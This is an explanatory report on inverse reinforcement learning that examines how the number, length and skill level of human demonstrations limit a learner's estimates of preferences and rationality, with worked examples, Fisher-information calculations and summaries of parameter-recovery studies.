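# How the number and length of demonstrations limit what can be inferred about a person's preferences and skill

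## What the learner observes and what it infers

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what an agent wants from a record of what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a designer writes a reward, which is a numerical score for the things that can happen, and a program searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. People often find it easier to demonstrate a task than to write a score for it. Arora and Doshi (2021) point out in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* that a score also tends to carry over to new circumstances better than copied movements do. They cite a remote-controlled helicopter as an early success. Engineers inferred an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then used those preferences to train the helicopter.

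Much of this work assumes that the demonstrator is good at the task, or at least that the learner knows in advance how good they are. Neither assumption is safe with ordinary people. Someone who drives a robot through an area marked off-limits may not care about the marking, or may care but have made a mistake. Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward Preferences From Human Demonstrations*, therefore argue that a robot should learn the person's level of expertise along with their objectives. This is called joint inference, and it requires the robot to estimate both from the same few actions.

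It is not obvious how many demonstrations the learner needs, how long they must be, or how skilled the person giving them should be. By some measures of accuracy, but not others, highly skilled people give the learner less information because their paths are short and nearly perfect. How accuracy is defined therefore matters more here than usual.

### A robot on a floor

In the kind of task Carreno-Medrano and colleagues use, a person steers a robot across a floor that has preferred roads and restricted zones. A *state* is the robot's position, and an *action* is one steering command. A *demonstration*, or *episode*, is one recorded run from a start state to the end of the task, written as a sequence of states and the actions taken in them. The learner is given this record and the rules of how the floor works, including which tile each command leads to, but not the person's reasons.

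To make the reasons something a program can estimate, researchers describe each tile by *features*, here whether it is road and whether it is restricted, and give the person a *reward weight* for each feature. The reward for a move is the weighted sum

r(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a) = θ_road × φ_road + θ_restricted × φ_restricted,

where φ is 1 if the move enters a tile of that type and 0 if it doesn't. The vector θ is the model of the person's preferences.

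A very small floor makes the arithmetic easy to do by hand. From the start, the robot can go left onto a plain tile or right onto a restricted one. From the plain tile it can move to another plain tile or a restricted one, and from the restricted tile it can move to a road tile or another restricted one. The next move reaches the goal. Every route takes three moves, so speed doesn't affect the choice. Suppose there are two kinds of driver. The cautious driver has weights (1, −2), which give one point for a road tile and minus two for a restricted one. The indifferent driver has weights (1, 0) and likes roads just as much but doesn't mind restricted tiles.

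| Route | Total for the cautious driver | Total for the indifferent driver |
|---|---|---|
| plain, then plain | 0 | 0 |
| plain, then restricted | −2 | 0 |
| restricted, then road | −1 | 1 |
| restricted, then restricted | −4 | 0 |

The cautious driver's best route stays on plain floor. The indifferent driver's best route cuts through the restricted tile to reach the road.

### How values become choices

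If people always took the best route, the table would be the whole model. They don't, so the learner needs a rule for how often they fall short. The standard one is the Boltzmann, or noisily rational, choice model:

P(a | s) = exp(b × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(b × Q(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ available in state s, and Q(s, a) is the value of an action: its immediate reward plus whatever it leads to. The *rationality coefficient* b says how strongly choices favour better actions. At b = 0 every action is equally likely. As b grows, the probability piles up on the best one. A gap of one unit in value multiplies the odds by e^b, so a person with b = 0.69 prefers the better of two such actions by 2 to 1 and a person with b = 2.08 by 8 to 1. Those two values will serve as low and high skill below.

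Researchers use this rule mostly out of convenience and habit, but there is also a principled case for it. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) proves that it is the only rule that satisfies a short list of axioms. The central axiom requires that the relative odds of two actions depend only on the difference in their values, whatever other actions are available. Pitis notes that this breaks down when actions are near-duplicates. If the robot's controller has two buttons that both mean "right", the formula counts right twice, though nobody's preferences have changed. Pitis intends the axioms as a standard for designing agents and does not claim that they describe people, so they don't settle whether a real driver behaves this way.

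The value Q has to look ahead, because a dull move can open onto a good one. The usual way of doing this is with *soft values*, which two equations define in terms of each other:

V(s) = (1/b) × log Σ exp(b × Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × E[V(s′)]

The discount γ shrinks later rewards but equals 1 in the example. E is the average over the states s′ that might come next. Ordinary planning sets V(s) to the value of the best action in s. The log-sum-exp replaces that hard maximum with what *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls a "soft" maximum. The calculation starts at the end of the task and works backwards.

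For the cautious driver with low skill, the two moves available on the first plain tile are worth 0 and −2, which gives that tile a soft value of 0.32. The moves on the first restricted tile are worth 1 and −2, which gives it a soft value of 1.17. At the start, going left is therefore worth 0 + 0.32 = 0.32, and going right is worth −2 + 1.17 = −0.83. A driver who considered only the next tile would go right 20% of the time, but one who also considers the tiles beyond it goes right 31% of the time.

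The 0.32 is odd because nothing reachable from the plain tile is worth more than 0. This driver enters the restricted tile by mistake one time in five, so the average from the plain tile is −0.4. The remaining 0.72 is an entropy bonus, which Pitis interprets as the value of having a choice at all. Other papers leave the bonus out. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) uses the ordinary optimal value, which assumes the person will act perfectly from the next step on. The variants give nearly the same values for a skilled driver but different ones for a clumsy driver, which matters when comparing skill estimates across papers.

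### The likelihood of an episode

The choice rule gives the probability of one action. The probability of a whole episode, for given weights and a given b, is the product of the probabilities of its actions:

P(episode | θ, b) = P(a₁ | s₁) × P(a₂ | s₂) × … × P(a_T | s_T).

The learner can multiply the probabilities of the moves because, in this model, earlier moves don't affect the probability of the next one once the state, the weights and b are fixed. Chance may also affect where a move leads, for example when a wheel slips, but those probabilities are the same whatever the driver wants, so they cancel when the learner compares hypotheses. The probabilities of separate episodes multiply in the same way. A move with no alternative, like the last one onto the goal, contributes a factor of 1, so it adds no information.

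When each action has only one possible outcome and γ = 1, each complete route has a weight of exp(b × its total reward), and the product simplifies to the route's weight divided by the sum of all the routes' weights. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, derives this exponential form for maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The probability of a single action is the total weight of the routes still open that include it, divided by the total weight of all routes still open.

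All of this assumes that the person is only trying to do the task. People who know that someone is learning from them behave differently. Ho and colleagues had participants move to a goal in a grid, asking some just to reach it and others to show a partner where it was. On trials where one way of entering the goal showed its location more clearly, participants who were showing a partner took that way an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for those who were just reaching the goal. A learner that applies the plain choice rule to such a demonstration is using the wrong likelihood, though the error may be harmless or even helpful here, because Ho and colleagues report that standard algorithms learned better from people who were showing.

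### One update by hand

Suppose the driver is either cautious or indifferent and has either low or high skill, and the learner initially assigns each of the four combinations a probability of one quarter. It then watches the robot go right onto the restricted tile, and from there onto the road.

For the indifferent driver with high skill, e^b is 8, so the four routes in the table have weights 1, 1, 8 and 1, which add up to 11. The routes that begin by going right have a combined weight of 9, so the probability of going right is 9/11, or 0.818. The road has 8 of that 9, so the probability of then continuing to the road is 8/9, or 0.889. For the cautious driver with low skill, e^b is 2 and the weights are 1, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/16. The probability of going right is 9/29, or 0.310, and the probability of then continuing to the road is again 8/9. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood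 and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

| Hypothesis | Goes right | Then takes the road | Belief after one action | Belief after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cautious, low skill | 0.310 | 0.889 | 0.169 | 0.182 |
| cautious, high skill | 0.110 | 0.998 | 0.060 | 0.072 |
| indifferent, low skill | 0.600 | 0.667 | 0.326 | 0.264 |
| indifferent, high skill | 0.818 | 0.889 | 0.445 | 0.481 |

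The first action raises the learner's belief that the driver is indifferent from 0.50 to 0.77, but its overall belief that the driver is highly skilled barely changes, from 0.50 to 0.505. The move's implications for skill depend on the driver's preferences. Entering the restricted tile was a mistake if the driver is cautious, which suggests low skill, but the right move if the driver is indifferent, which suggests high skill. After both actions, the cautious driver is about two and a half times as likely to be clumsy as skilled, while the indifferent driver is nearly twice as likely to be skilled as clumsy.

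Because skill and preferences are entangled, a wrong guess about skill distorts the estimate of preferences. From the same two moves, a learner that assumed high skill would now hold odds of 6.6 to 1 that the driver is indifferent to restricted zones, while one that assumed low skill would hold odds of 1.5 to 1. Most current Bayesian methods assume a skill level, since they need the designer to set b. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges this and leaves inferring b along with the other unknowns to future work.

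If the driver had moved to the second restricted tile instead of the road, the learner's belief in low skill would have jumped to 0.72, because that move is poor for either kind of driver.

Real implementations do the same calculation over many more hypotheses. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues also use a discrete set of candidates, and describe updating either after each action or after a full episode. The product rule guarantees that both give the same final result.

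### Skill by whose standard?

In this model, b measures how reliably a person acts on their own weights. The indifferent driver who cuts through the restricted zone every time therefore counts as highly skilled, but would still fail the site's safety test.

The distinction between preferences and skill is easy to lose because educational testing uses the same formula to measure skill. LaMar (2017), in *Markov Decision Process Measurement Model*, found that the resulting estimates tracked students' posttest results more closely than a conventional model that scored only outcomes. In that setting, the task designer fixes the goal, and b measures the student's ability to reach it. Xu and Ji (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Measurement Model*, note that if a student has a different goal in mind, the difference may show up as low ability. Joint inference is meant to separate goals from ability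 by letting the weights vary too. It can't do so completely, because doubling every weight and halving b leaves every choice probability unchanged.

Papers also differ in notation, which can mislead readers. Many use β for the rationality coefficient. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues do this in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), and warn in a footnote that others use the symbol for its inverse. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues use β for that inverse, the *temperature*, so a high β means low skill. Ho and colleagues call their parameter an inverse temperature, but it is a temperature, because choices become perfect as it goes to zero. From here on, this report uses b for the rationality coefficient and τ = 1/b for the temperature, whatever letter a paper uses. The low-skill driver above has τ = 1.44 and the high-skill driver has τ = 0.48.

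### Three ways to be wrong

A simulated demonstrator has known weights and a known temperature, so researchers can check the learner's estimates against them. They mainly use three measures, and the same estimate can score well on one and poorly on another.

*Cosine similarity* compares the inferred weights θ̂ with the true ones by direction alone:

cos(θ, θ̂) = (θ · θ̂) / (‖θ‖ × ‖θ̂‖).

It is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Ignoring length is sensible, given that scale and skill trade off against each other. (Carreno-Medrano and colleagues print the formula as one minus a ratio with squared norms, but their text treats 1 as most similar, as here.)

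*Absolute error in temperature* is |τ − τ̂|, and it is not interchangeable with error in b. An error of 0.1 could come from mistaking a temperature of 0.1 for 0.2, which means mistaking b = 10 for b = 5, or from mistaking 2.0 for 2.1, which means mistaking b = 0.50 for b = 0.48. Highly skilled people all have temperatures in a narrow band near zero, where even a bad estimate of b can produce a small error in temperature.

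*Policy regret* asks what the mistake costs. Let the learner plan the best behaviour for its inferred weights, and then score that behaviour by the demonstrator's true reward:

regret = V(best policy for θ) − V(best policy for θ̂), with both values computed under θ.

Ghosal and colleagues use a normalised version and plan for the average of the weights the learner still considers possible. Arora and Doshi describe a similar measure, inverse learning error, which compares the value of the expert's own policy with that of the learned one. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues use "regret" for a different quantity, which compares the soft value under the true reward with the soft value under the inferred one. These values can differ even where the behaviour is identical.

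After the two-action update, the inferred weights can have high cosine similarity to the true weights and still lead to regret. Averaging over the four hypotheses gives inferred weights of about (1, −0.51), for which the best route runs through the restricted tile to the road. If the driver is indifferent, the cosine is 0.89 and the regret is zero. If the driver is cautious, the cosine is still 0.80, but the regret is 1 because the robot takes a route worth −1 when one worth 0 was available. The inferred and cautious weights differ only slightly in direction, but the best route changes between them.

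A learner can also infer the wrong weights and still choose the best route. Suppose the true weights are the cautious (1, −2) and the learner infers (−3, −1), which describes a driver who hates roads and slightly dislikes restricted zones. The cosine is −0.14, about as bad as guessing. Yet the best route under both sets of weights is plain floor all the way, so the regret is zero. Rewards affect behaviour only by determining which actions are best, and many weight vectors make the same actions best. In the extreme case, which Arora and Doshi trace to Ng and Russell, a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with anything a person might do, because every action is then equally good.

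Low regret on one floor is therefore evidence only about that floor. On a floor with an open path to the goal, the robot that learned (−3, −1) will go out of its way to avoid the one thing its teacher liked.

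## What a single action reveals about preferences and skill

The evidence in each action limits how accurate the learner's estimates can be, whichever measure of accuracy it uses. In the two-move example, the robot's first move changed the learner's belief about preferences a lot and its belief about skill hardly at all. *Fisher information* quantifies this evidence by measuring how much the probability of an observation changes when the unknown parameter changes slightly. If a person would act almost identically with b = 2 and b = 2.1, the learner can't tell which value is right by watching them.

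Fisher information has two useful properties, both stated in *Least Inferable Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2018). It is additive, so n independent observations of the same kind carry n times the information of one. It also limits precision, because the variance of an unbiased estimate can't be smaller than one divided by the total information (the Cramér–Rao bound). If each action carries 0.25 units of information, 100 actions carry 25, and the standard error can't fall below 1/√25 = 0.2. Except where a source is named, the worked figures below are this report's own calculations.

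### The information in one choice

Take a single state and hold the action values fixed, so that Q(a) is a known number for each action. The logarithm of the choice rule is

log P(a) = b × Q(a) − log Σ exp(b × Q(a′)).

Differentiating with respect to b gives Q(a) − E[Q], where E[Q] is the average value of the available actions, weighting each by how often the person picks it. An action better than the person's own average therefore pushes the estimate of b up, and a worse one pushes it down. This difference averages out to zero, and the Fisher information is the average of its square:

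I(b) = Var(Q).

Since τ = 1/b, a small change in τ changes b by 1/τ² times as much. Information scales with the square of that factor:

I(τ) = Var(Q) / τ⁴.

For the reward weights, the derivative is b × (∇Q(a) − E[∇Q]), where ∇Q(a) lists how much the value of action a would change per unit change in each weight. This gives

I(θ) = b² × Cov(∇Q).

On the robot's floor, ∇Q(a) is the expected number of road tiles and of restricted tiles that the person will enter after taking action a. If every move leads to the same expected number of road tiles, the person's choice provides no information about how much they like roads.

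All of this also applies outside robotics. *Enjoying Non-linearity in Multinomial Logistic Bandits* (2025) derives the information matrix for any softmax choice, diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the vector of choice probabilities. All three formulas follow from this matrix by the chain rule. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) works out the case where an expert picks one item from a set, with b absorbed into the weights.

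With two actions whose values differ by Δ, Var(Q) is Δ² × p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of the better action. The next table sets Δ = 1. Its last column gives the relative information about b, b² × Var(Q), which measures how well the learner can estimate b in percentage terms. The relative information about τ is the same.

| b | τ | Picks the better action | I(b) | I(τ) | Relative information |
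|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 52% | 0.25 | 0.00002 | 0.002 |
| 0.69 | 1.44 | 67% | 0.22 | 0.051 | 0.11 |
| 2.08 | 0.48 | 89% | 0.099 | 1.8 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 4.2 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.00005 | 0.45 | 0.005 |

Between b = 0.69 and b = 5, the information about b falls by a factor of 33, while the information about the temperature τ rises by a factor of 81, even though b and τ describe the same behaviour. Over this range, greater skill therefore increases the error in estimates of b and reduces the error in estimates of τ. Relative information peaks at b = 2.4, where the person picks the better action 92% of the time. After 100 actions, the best attainable standard error is about 15% of b for the high-skill driver, whose b is 2.08, and about 150% for someone with b = 10.

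### When the values depend on skill

The derivation held Q fixed, but the soft values that Carreno-Medrano and colleagues use depend on b themselves.

The formula still holds with one substitution. When Q can change with b, the derivative of b × Q(a) with respect to b is the average reward the person will collect after taking a, counting their mistakes but excluding the entropy bonus. The information about b is the variance of this expected reward across actions.

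At the start, the cautious driver with low skill goes right 31% of the time. The soft values of the two moves differ by 1.15, while the plain expected rewards, −0.40 for left and −1.33 for right, differ by 0.93. The information about skill in this action is therefore 0.28 if the soft values are held fixed and 0.19 if their dependence on skill is included. A learner that ignored this dependence would overstate its information about this driver by about half.

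The formula for θ has the same form, where ∇Q is the expected feature counts under the person's own noisy behaviour. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the matching identity for a whole episode, again with one over the temperature as the multiplier.

### Random choices and near-certain ones

Someone who acts at random ignores their preferences, so their actions can't reveal them. The formula for θ reflects this through the factor b², which is zero when choices are random. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) uses the same choice rule to measure how closely an agent follows expected utility, and notes that the parameters behind the values become locally unidentified at b = 0.

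When b is large, the person picks the better action so reliably that a change in preferences barely alters their choices. Suppose a change in the weights widens the gap between two actions from 1 to 1.1. Someone with b = 2.4 goes from picking the better action 91.7% of the time to 93.3%. Someone with b = 10 goes from about 4.5 mistakes in 100,000 actions to 1.7, a difference too small to notice in an ordinary set of demonstrations. In the formula, p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially as b increases, while b² grows only quadratically. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) describes the same problem in recovering a slot-machine player's beliefs from its choices. Once the player has settled on one machine, many different beliefs produce essentially the same behaviour.

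The exception is when the two best actions are exactly tied. Even a very skilled person then splits their choices evenly between them, and a tiny change in the weights would make them favor one. If the two actions differ in their features, the information about θ grows with b² and never falls. If all the available actions are tied, the choice carries no information about b, because any b produces an even split.

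### What a perfect choice leaves open

Suppose the direct way across a floor passes through a restricted zone, and the way around it takes four extra steps. Each step carries a penalty of 1 and crossing the zone carries a penalty of w, so going around is better by w − 4. If a perfect expert goes around, the learner can conclude only that avoiding the zone is worth more than four extra steps. The expert would make the same choice whether w was 5 or 5,000. Watching the same expert cross the same floor a thousand times would not narrow the range of possible values.

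Ghosal and colleagues show in general that, as the b the learner assumes goes to infinity, its posterior becomes its prior restricted to the reward functions that make the observed choice the best one. If the prior on w is uniform from 0 to 20, the posterior is uniform from 4 to 20, with a mean of 12, whether the true value is 5 or 19. If the learner assumes a finite b, larger penalties make the detour more likely, so repeated detours push its estimate of w up towards the prior's upper limit.

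Suppose another person goes around only 70% of the time. The odds are 0.7/0.3 = 2.33, and the choice rule sets the logarithm of the odds equal to b times the value gap, so b × (w − 4) = log 2.33 = 0.85. This person's choices give a value for the product b × (w − 4), whereas the expert's gave only an inequality.

However, the frequency of detours measures a product, so the zone's estimated cost depends on b. The zone costs this person 4.41 steps if b = 2.08 and 5.22 steps if b = 0.69. Helzner deals with this trade-off by fixing the scale so that the worst consequence is always worth 0 and the best is always worth 1. Estimating the frequency precisely also takes many trips. After 100 trips with 70 detours, the product is estimated at 0.85, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 1.27.

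A perfect expert's trips can reveal w much more precisely than this if the floors vary. If the expert goes around when the detour is four steps and cuts through when it is six, w must lie between 4 and 6. If w is initially known to lie between 0 and 16, four trips on well-chosen floors are enough to narrow it to an interval one step wide, because each trip halves the range. The informative trips are those in which the expert finds the two routes almost equally good. If every detour were very short or very long, the expert's choices would hardly narrow the range.

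The expert's skill is harder to measure than their preferences. If every observed choice is the best one, the likelihood keeps rising as the skill parameter b rises, so no finite b fits best. Helzner compares this to complete separation in logistic regression, where the data split perfectly between the two outcomes and the estimate grows without limit, and notes that only the prior then keeps the estimate of b finite.

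### How many actions it takes to tell two skill levels apart

Suppose the learner is given the two action values, which differ by 1, and must infer whether a person's temperature τ is 0.5 or 1. A person with τ = 0.5 would pick the better action 88.1% of the time, and a person with τ = 1 would pick it 73.1% of the time. Each choice of the better action therefore multiplies the odds in favour of τ = 0.5 by 0.881/0.731 = 1.20, and each choice of the worse action multiplies them by 0.119/0.269 = 0.44.

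If 0.5 is correct, the logarithm of the odds rises on average by 0.881 × 0.186 − 0.119 × 0.814 = 0.067 per action. Odds of 20 to 1 have a logarithm of 3.0, so the learner can expect to need about 45 actions to reach them. The same calculation gives these counts for other pairs and for a much smaller gap in value.

| True temperature, and the alternative | Actions needed, gap of 1 | Actions needed, gap of 0.05 |
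|---|---|---|
| 0.5 against 1 | 45 | 9,600 |
| 5 against 10 | 2,400 | 960,000 |
| 0.01 against 0.09 | 200,000 | 7 |

People with temperatures of 5 and 10 both choose almost at random when the gap is 1. They pick the better action 55% and 52% of the time, and it takes thousands of actions to detect a difference that small.

People with temperatures of 0.01 and 0.09 are both close to perfect. The one at 0.09 makes a mistake about once in 67,000 actions and the one at 0.01 effectively never does, so the learner has to see a long run without mistakes to conclude that the temperature is 0.01. Mistaking 0.01 for 0.09 is an error of only 0.08 in temperature, but the estimate of b would be 11 instead of 100.

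When the gap shrinks to 0.05, the person with τ = 0.01 still picks the better action 99.3% of the time, but the one with τ = 0.09 does so only 64% of the time, so seven actions are enough to tell them apart. Near-ties like this are of little use for measuring the skill of anyone but an expert. Telling the first pair apart, which took 45 actions at the larger gap, now takes 9,600. The most useful gap for measuring b is about 2.4 times the person's temperature, where relative information peaks.

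Whether two options are nearly tied depends on the person's own values, which the learner in joint inference must estimate along with their skill. If it estimates a gap of 0.05 as 0.5, it will infer b = 10 from the expert's 99.3% when the true value is b = 100. So an expert's near-ties are good evidence of skill only once the learner has a good estimate of their preferences. But choosing the worse option at a near-tie loses very little value, so not knowing whether b is 11 or 100 may matter little to anyone who only wants to know how well the expert will do the task.

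### What recovery studies find

Psychologists who fit these models to people's choices routinely run a *parameter recovery* study first. They simulate choices with known parameters, fit the model to those choices and check whether the fit recovers the known values. In most of these studies, the simulated person has to learn the action values from experience, so the model also includes a *learning rate*, which controls how much each new outcome changes a value.

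*Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* reports a simulation of 1,000 people, each making 1,000 choices between two options that pay off 20% and 80% of the time. The fit recovered both b and the learning rate more accurately when b was between 1 and 10 than when it was outside that range. This is roughly what the formula for θ predicts, because when choices are nearly random or nearly certain, it is hard to infer what produced the values.

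The Fisher information roughly predicts that range. If the learned values settled at 0.2 and 0.8, a gap of 0.6, the best attainable standard error after 1,000 choices would be about 5% of b at b = 4, about 11% at b = 1 and b = 10, and over 100% at b = 0.1 and b = 20. The prediction is only rough because the simulated people's values keep changing while they learn.

The upper limit on b depends on how far apart the options are in value. *The Importance of Constraint Smoothness for Parameter Estimation in Computational Cognitive Modeling* (2018) reports, from its authors' experience, that raising b above about 10 has little visible effect on choices. That holds for one of its examples, in which the two options are worth 0.99 and 0.01. In its other example they are worth 0.51 and 0.49, and someone with b = 10 would pick the better one only 55% of the time, so raising b further would still change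 choices noticeably. This may also explain why *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* found good recovery for values of b up to 36, and trouble only when b was very low. The payoffs in that task shifted over time, so the options' values probably crossed often enough to produce near-ties.

In *Parameter estimation in softmax decision-making models with linear objective functions*, Reverdy and Leonard (2015) simulated a person with b = 4 choosing among ten options with known, randomly drawn values. They repeated the simulation 100 times for each number of choices. With fewer than 50 choices, the average estimate of b was too high, so a learner with little data will tend to overestimate people's skill. Above 100 choices, the spread of the estimates closely matched the spread predicted from the Fisher information.

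A learner needs more data to estimate more parameters. *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates in the two-stage decision task* simulated a task in which one choice leads to another and seven parameters are unknown. One of them, w, describes how much the person plans ahead instead of repeating whatever was rewarded last time. The table gives the rank correlation between true and recovered values.

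| Trials | b, first choice | b, second choice | Planning weight w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| 500 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| 5,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

A rank correlation measures how well the method orders people. It can be high even if every estimate is too large, so these figures can't be converted into errors in b or τ. Another model in the same study also used the time each choice took, and assumed that people decide faster when the options differ more in value. Including response times raised the correlation for w after 200 trials from 0.61 to 0.90. When a choice is nearly certain, the choice itself reveals little about the size of the value gap, but its speed may still indicate that size.

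High recovery scores can also depend on what the researchers chose not to estimate. *Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans* used a deterministic task, and the learning rate and softmax temperature traded off so strongly that the models couldn't estimate them separately. The researchers fixed the learning rate at 0.06 for everyone, then recovered all the remaining parameters with correlations above 0.99. They also checked that their model comparison didn't depend on the value they had picked. A simulation in which a robot assumes a skill level and then recovers preferences accurately is the same kind of test.

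Preferences are often harder to recover than skill, partly because they take more parameters to describe. When *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) fitted utility functions with more parameters, the overall correlation between true and recovered values fell from 0.97 with one parameter to 0.44 with nine. In Helzner's simulations of 50 agents, the 90% intervals for the skill parameter b contained the true value 45 times, although they widened as b grew. The same choices only loosely constrained the agents' beliefs and utilities, because a change in one could offset a change in the other. Helzner then replaced some of the choices with lotteries whose probabilities were stated, keeping the total number of choices the same. In theory this is enough to identify the utilities, but it narrowed their intervals by less than 1%.

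## How the length of a demonstration changes the evidence

A demonstration that ends at the goal lasts longer when the person takes wrong turns. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues suggest that experts may therefore yield worse estimates, because their simulated experts reach the target in fewer steps and give the robot fewer actions to learn from. However, the correlation found in the study between length and accuracy changes direction depending on the measure. Skill affects the evidence in a demonstration by changing both the number of actions and how much each one reveals.

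### A walk to a goal ten steps away

Suppose a person stands on a long line with the goal ten steps to the right. At each step they move right with probability p and left otherwise, and the episode ends when they reach the goal. Moving right is always better by one unit of value, and the learner knows this. The gap would be one unit if each step reduced value by half a unit, since a step left adds two steps to the trip. The figures for this walk and the other worked examples in this section are this report's own calculations.

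Because the choices are independent and identical, Wald's identity applies. It covers sums that stop at a moment determined by the steps so far, and it sets the expected total equal to the expected number of steps times the average step. Each step brings the person closer by p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, and the total is always 10, so

expected length = 10 / (2p − 1).

A companion identity for variances does the same for Fisher information:

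information per episode = expected length × information per action.

A standard error of 20% of b requires a total relative information of 1/0.2² = 25. The last column is 25 divided by the information per episode, rounded up.

| p | b | Expected length | Relative information per action | Relative information per episode | Episodes for a 20% error in b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 50 | 0.039 | 2.0 | 13 |
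| 0.75 | 1.10 | 20 | 0.23 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 12.5 | 0.43 | 5.4 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 10.2 | 0.21 | 2.1 | 12 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 10.0 | 0.048 | 0.48 | 53 |

The expert at p = 0.999 does give the learner less information than the person at p = 0.9, but mostly because each action is less informative, which is not the reason Carreno-Medrano and colleagues suggest. Between p = 0.9 and p = 0.99, the expected length falls by 18% and the relative information per action by 52%. Between 0.99 and 0.999, the length falls by less than 2% and the information per action by 77%. The length levels off because no path can be shorter than ten steps, but the information per action keeps falling as the person's choices become more predictable.

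Long episodes don't guarantee much evidence either. At p = 0.51, an episode lasts 500 steps on average, but the learner would need about 125 such episodes because each step is so close to a coin toss.

The ranking also depends on how the learner's error is measured. The next table gives the lowest attainable standard error after ten episodes, for b and then for the temperature τ.

| p | Standard error in b | Standard error in τ |
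|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.062 |
| 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.047 |
| 0.999 | 3.2 | 0.066 |

Measured in b, the clumsiest of the five is the easiest to pin down. Measured in τ, the person at p = 0.99 is.

For the two most skilled people, these figures are too optimistic. Someone with p = 0.999 has a 59% chance of never taking a wrong step over 53 episodes, in which case no finite b fits best. Someone with p = 0.99 has a 30% chance of never taking one over 12 episodes. That chance falls below 5% after 30 episodes at p = 0.99 and after 300 at p = 0.999.

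In this walk, every wrong step needs one extra right step to undo it, so an episode with w wrong steps lasts exactly 10 + 2w steps. A learner that knew only each episode's length could therefore estimate b as well as one that saw every move.

### When the steps differ

In real tasks, the choices usually differ from one move to the next. Every episode on the small floor with four routes has three moves, which carry very different amounts of information. For the cautious driver with low skill, the first move carries 0.19 units of information about b. The second carries 0.64 if the driver went left and 0.89 if they went right, because the options beyond the restricted tile differ more in value. The last move carries none because the driver has no alternative. The expected total for the episode is about 0.9 units.

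In general, an episode's expected information is the sum, over all states, of the expected number of visits to a state times the information in a choice made there. A wrong turn therefore adds evidence only if it leads the person to a state where they have a real choice. A corridor with one exit makes the episode longer without giving the learner any more information.

A recording can also contain more entries than decisions. When Carreno-Medrano and colleagues analysed recordings of people steering a simulated robot through a warehouse, they kept one state per second because most users gave commands at about that rate. Keeping 20 states per second would produce 20 times as many entries for the same drive, and a learner that treated each entry as a separate choice would be far too confident in its inferences.

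Preferences affect length too, since someone who cares about restricted zones will take a longer route to avoid them. The six warehouse drivers in Carreno-Medrano and colleagues' data each drew their own roads and restricted zones, then drove one run. The three with inferred temperatures of about 0.3 took 147 actions on average, and the three with temperatures of 0.87 to 1.0 took 159. But the two groups' lengths overlapped, so length alone was a poor guide to inferred skill. One driver took 132 actions and had an inferred temperature of 0.87, while another took 162 and had one of 0.3.

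The driver who took 132 actions shows why the learner can't equate a short run with high skill. The learner's beliefs about this person were split between a skilled driver who didn't care about using roads and a clumsy one who didn't care about avoiding restricted zones. Nobody knows the drivers' true skill, so we can't tell from these data which was right.

### How much longer less skilled people take

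*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021) reports demonstration lengths for operators of different skill. Six people used smartphones to control simulated robot arms. The researchers labelled two operators "better", two "okay" and two "worse". The table gives the average number of recorded steps per demonstration in their dataset, robomimic.

| Task | Better | Okay | Worse | Worse divided by better |
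|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 72 | 94 | 145 | 2.0 |
| Can | 143 | 181 | 304 | 2.1 |
| Square | 185 | 265 | 357 | 1.9 |
| Transport (two arms, two operators) | 461 | 636 | 778 | 1.7 |

Each group has only two people, so some of the difference may come from personal habits. But the ordering is the same on all four tasks, and the less skilled operators took about twice as long as the most skilled.

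If every action revealed the same amount, a demonstration twice as long would provide twice the evidence. In the random walk, the relative information per action was nine times as high at p = 0.9 as at p = 0.999. Differences in length like those in these recordings could easily matter less than differences in predictability, although nobody has measured the information per action in the recordings.

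Some of the extra length comes from slow movement rather than wrong choices. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) notes that novices typically move more slowly than experts and make more errors. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, separated slowness from one kind of error in the robomimic recordings of Square, a task in which the robot places a square nut on a rod. Even in runs where the robot picked up the nut once and never lost it, the worse operators took 1.74 times as long as the better ones to get from grasp to success. The plain choice model has no parameter for speed, so a learner using it may treat slow but correct movement as a series of poor decisions.

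### When the observer decides where the record ends

In the cases so far, a demonstration ended when the demonstrator reached the goal. Researchers often set the length themselves, which weakens or removes the link between length and skill. For example, the robomimic collection also contains demonstrations by trained programs, all exactly 150 steps long. Those programs ranged from early versions that never succeeded to late ones that succeeded 70–80% of the time, so we can't judge a program's skill from the length of its demonstrations.

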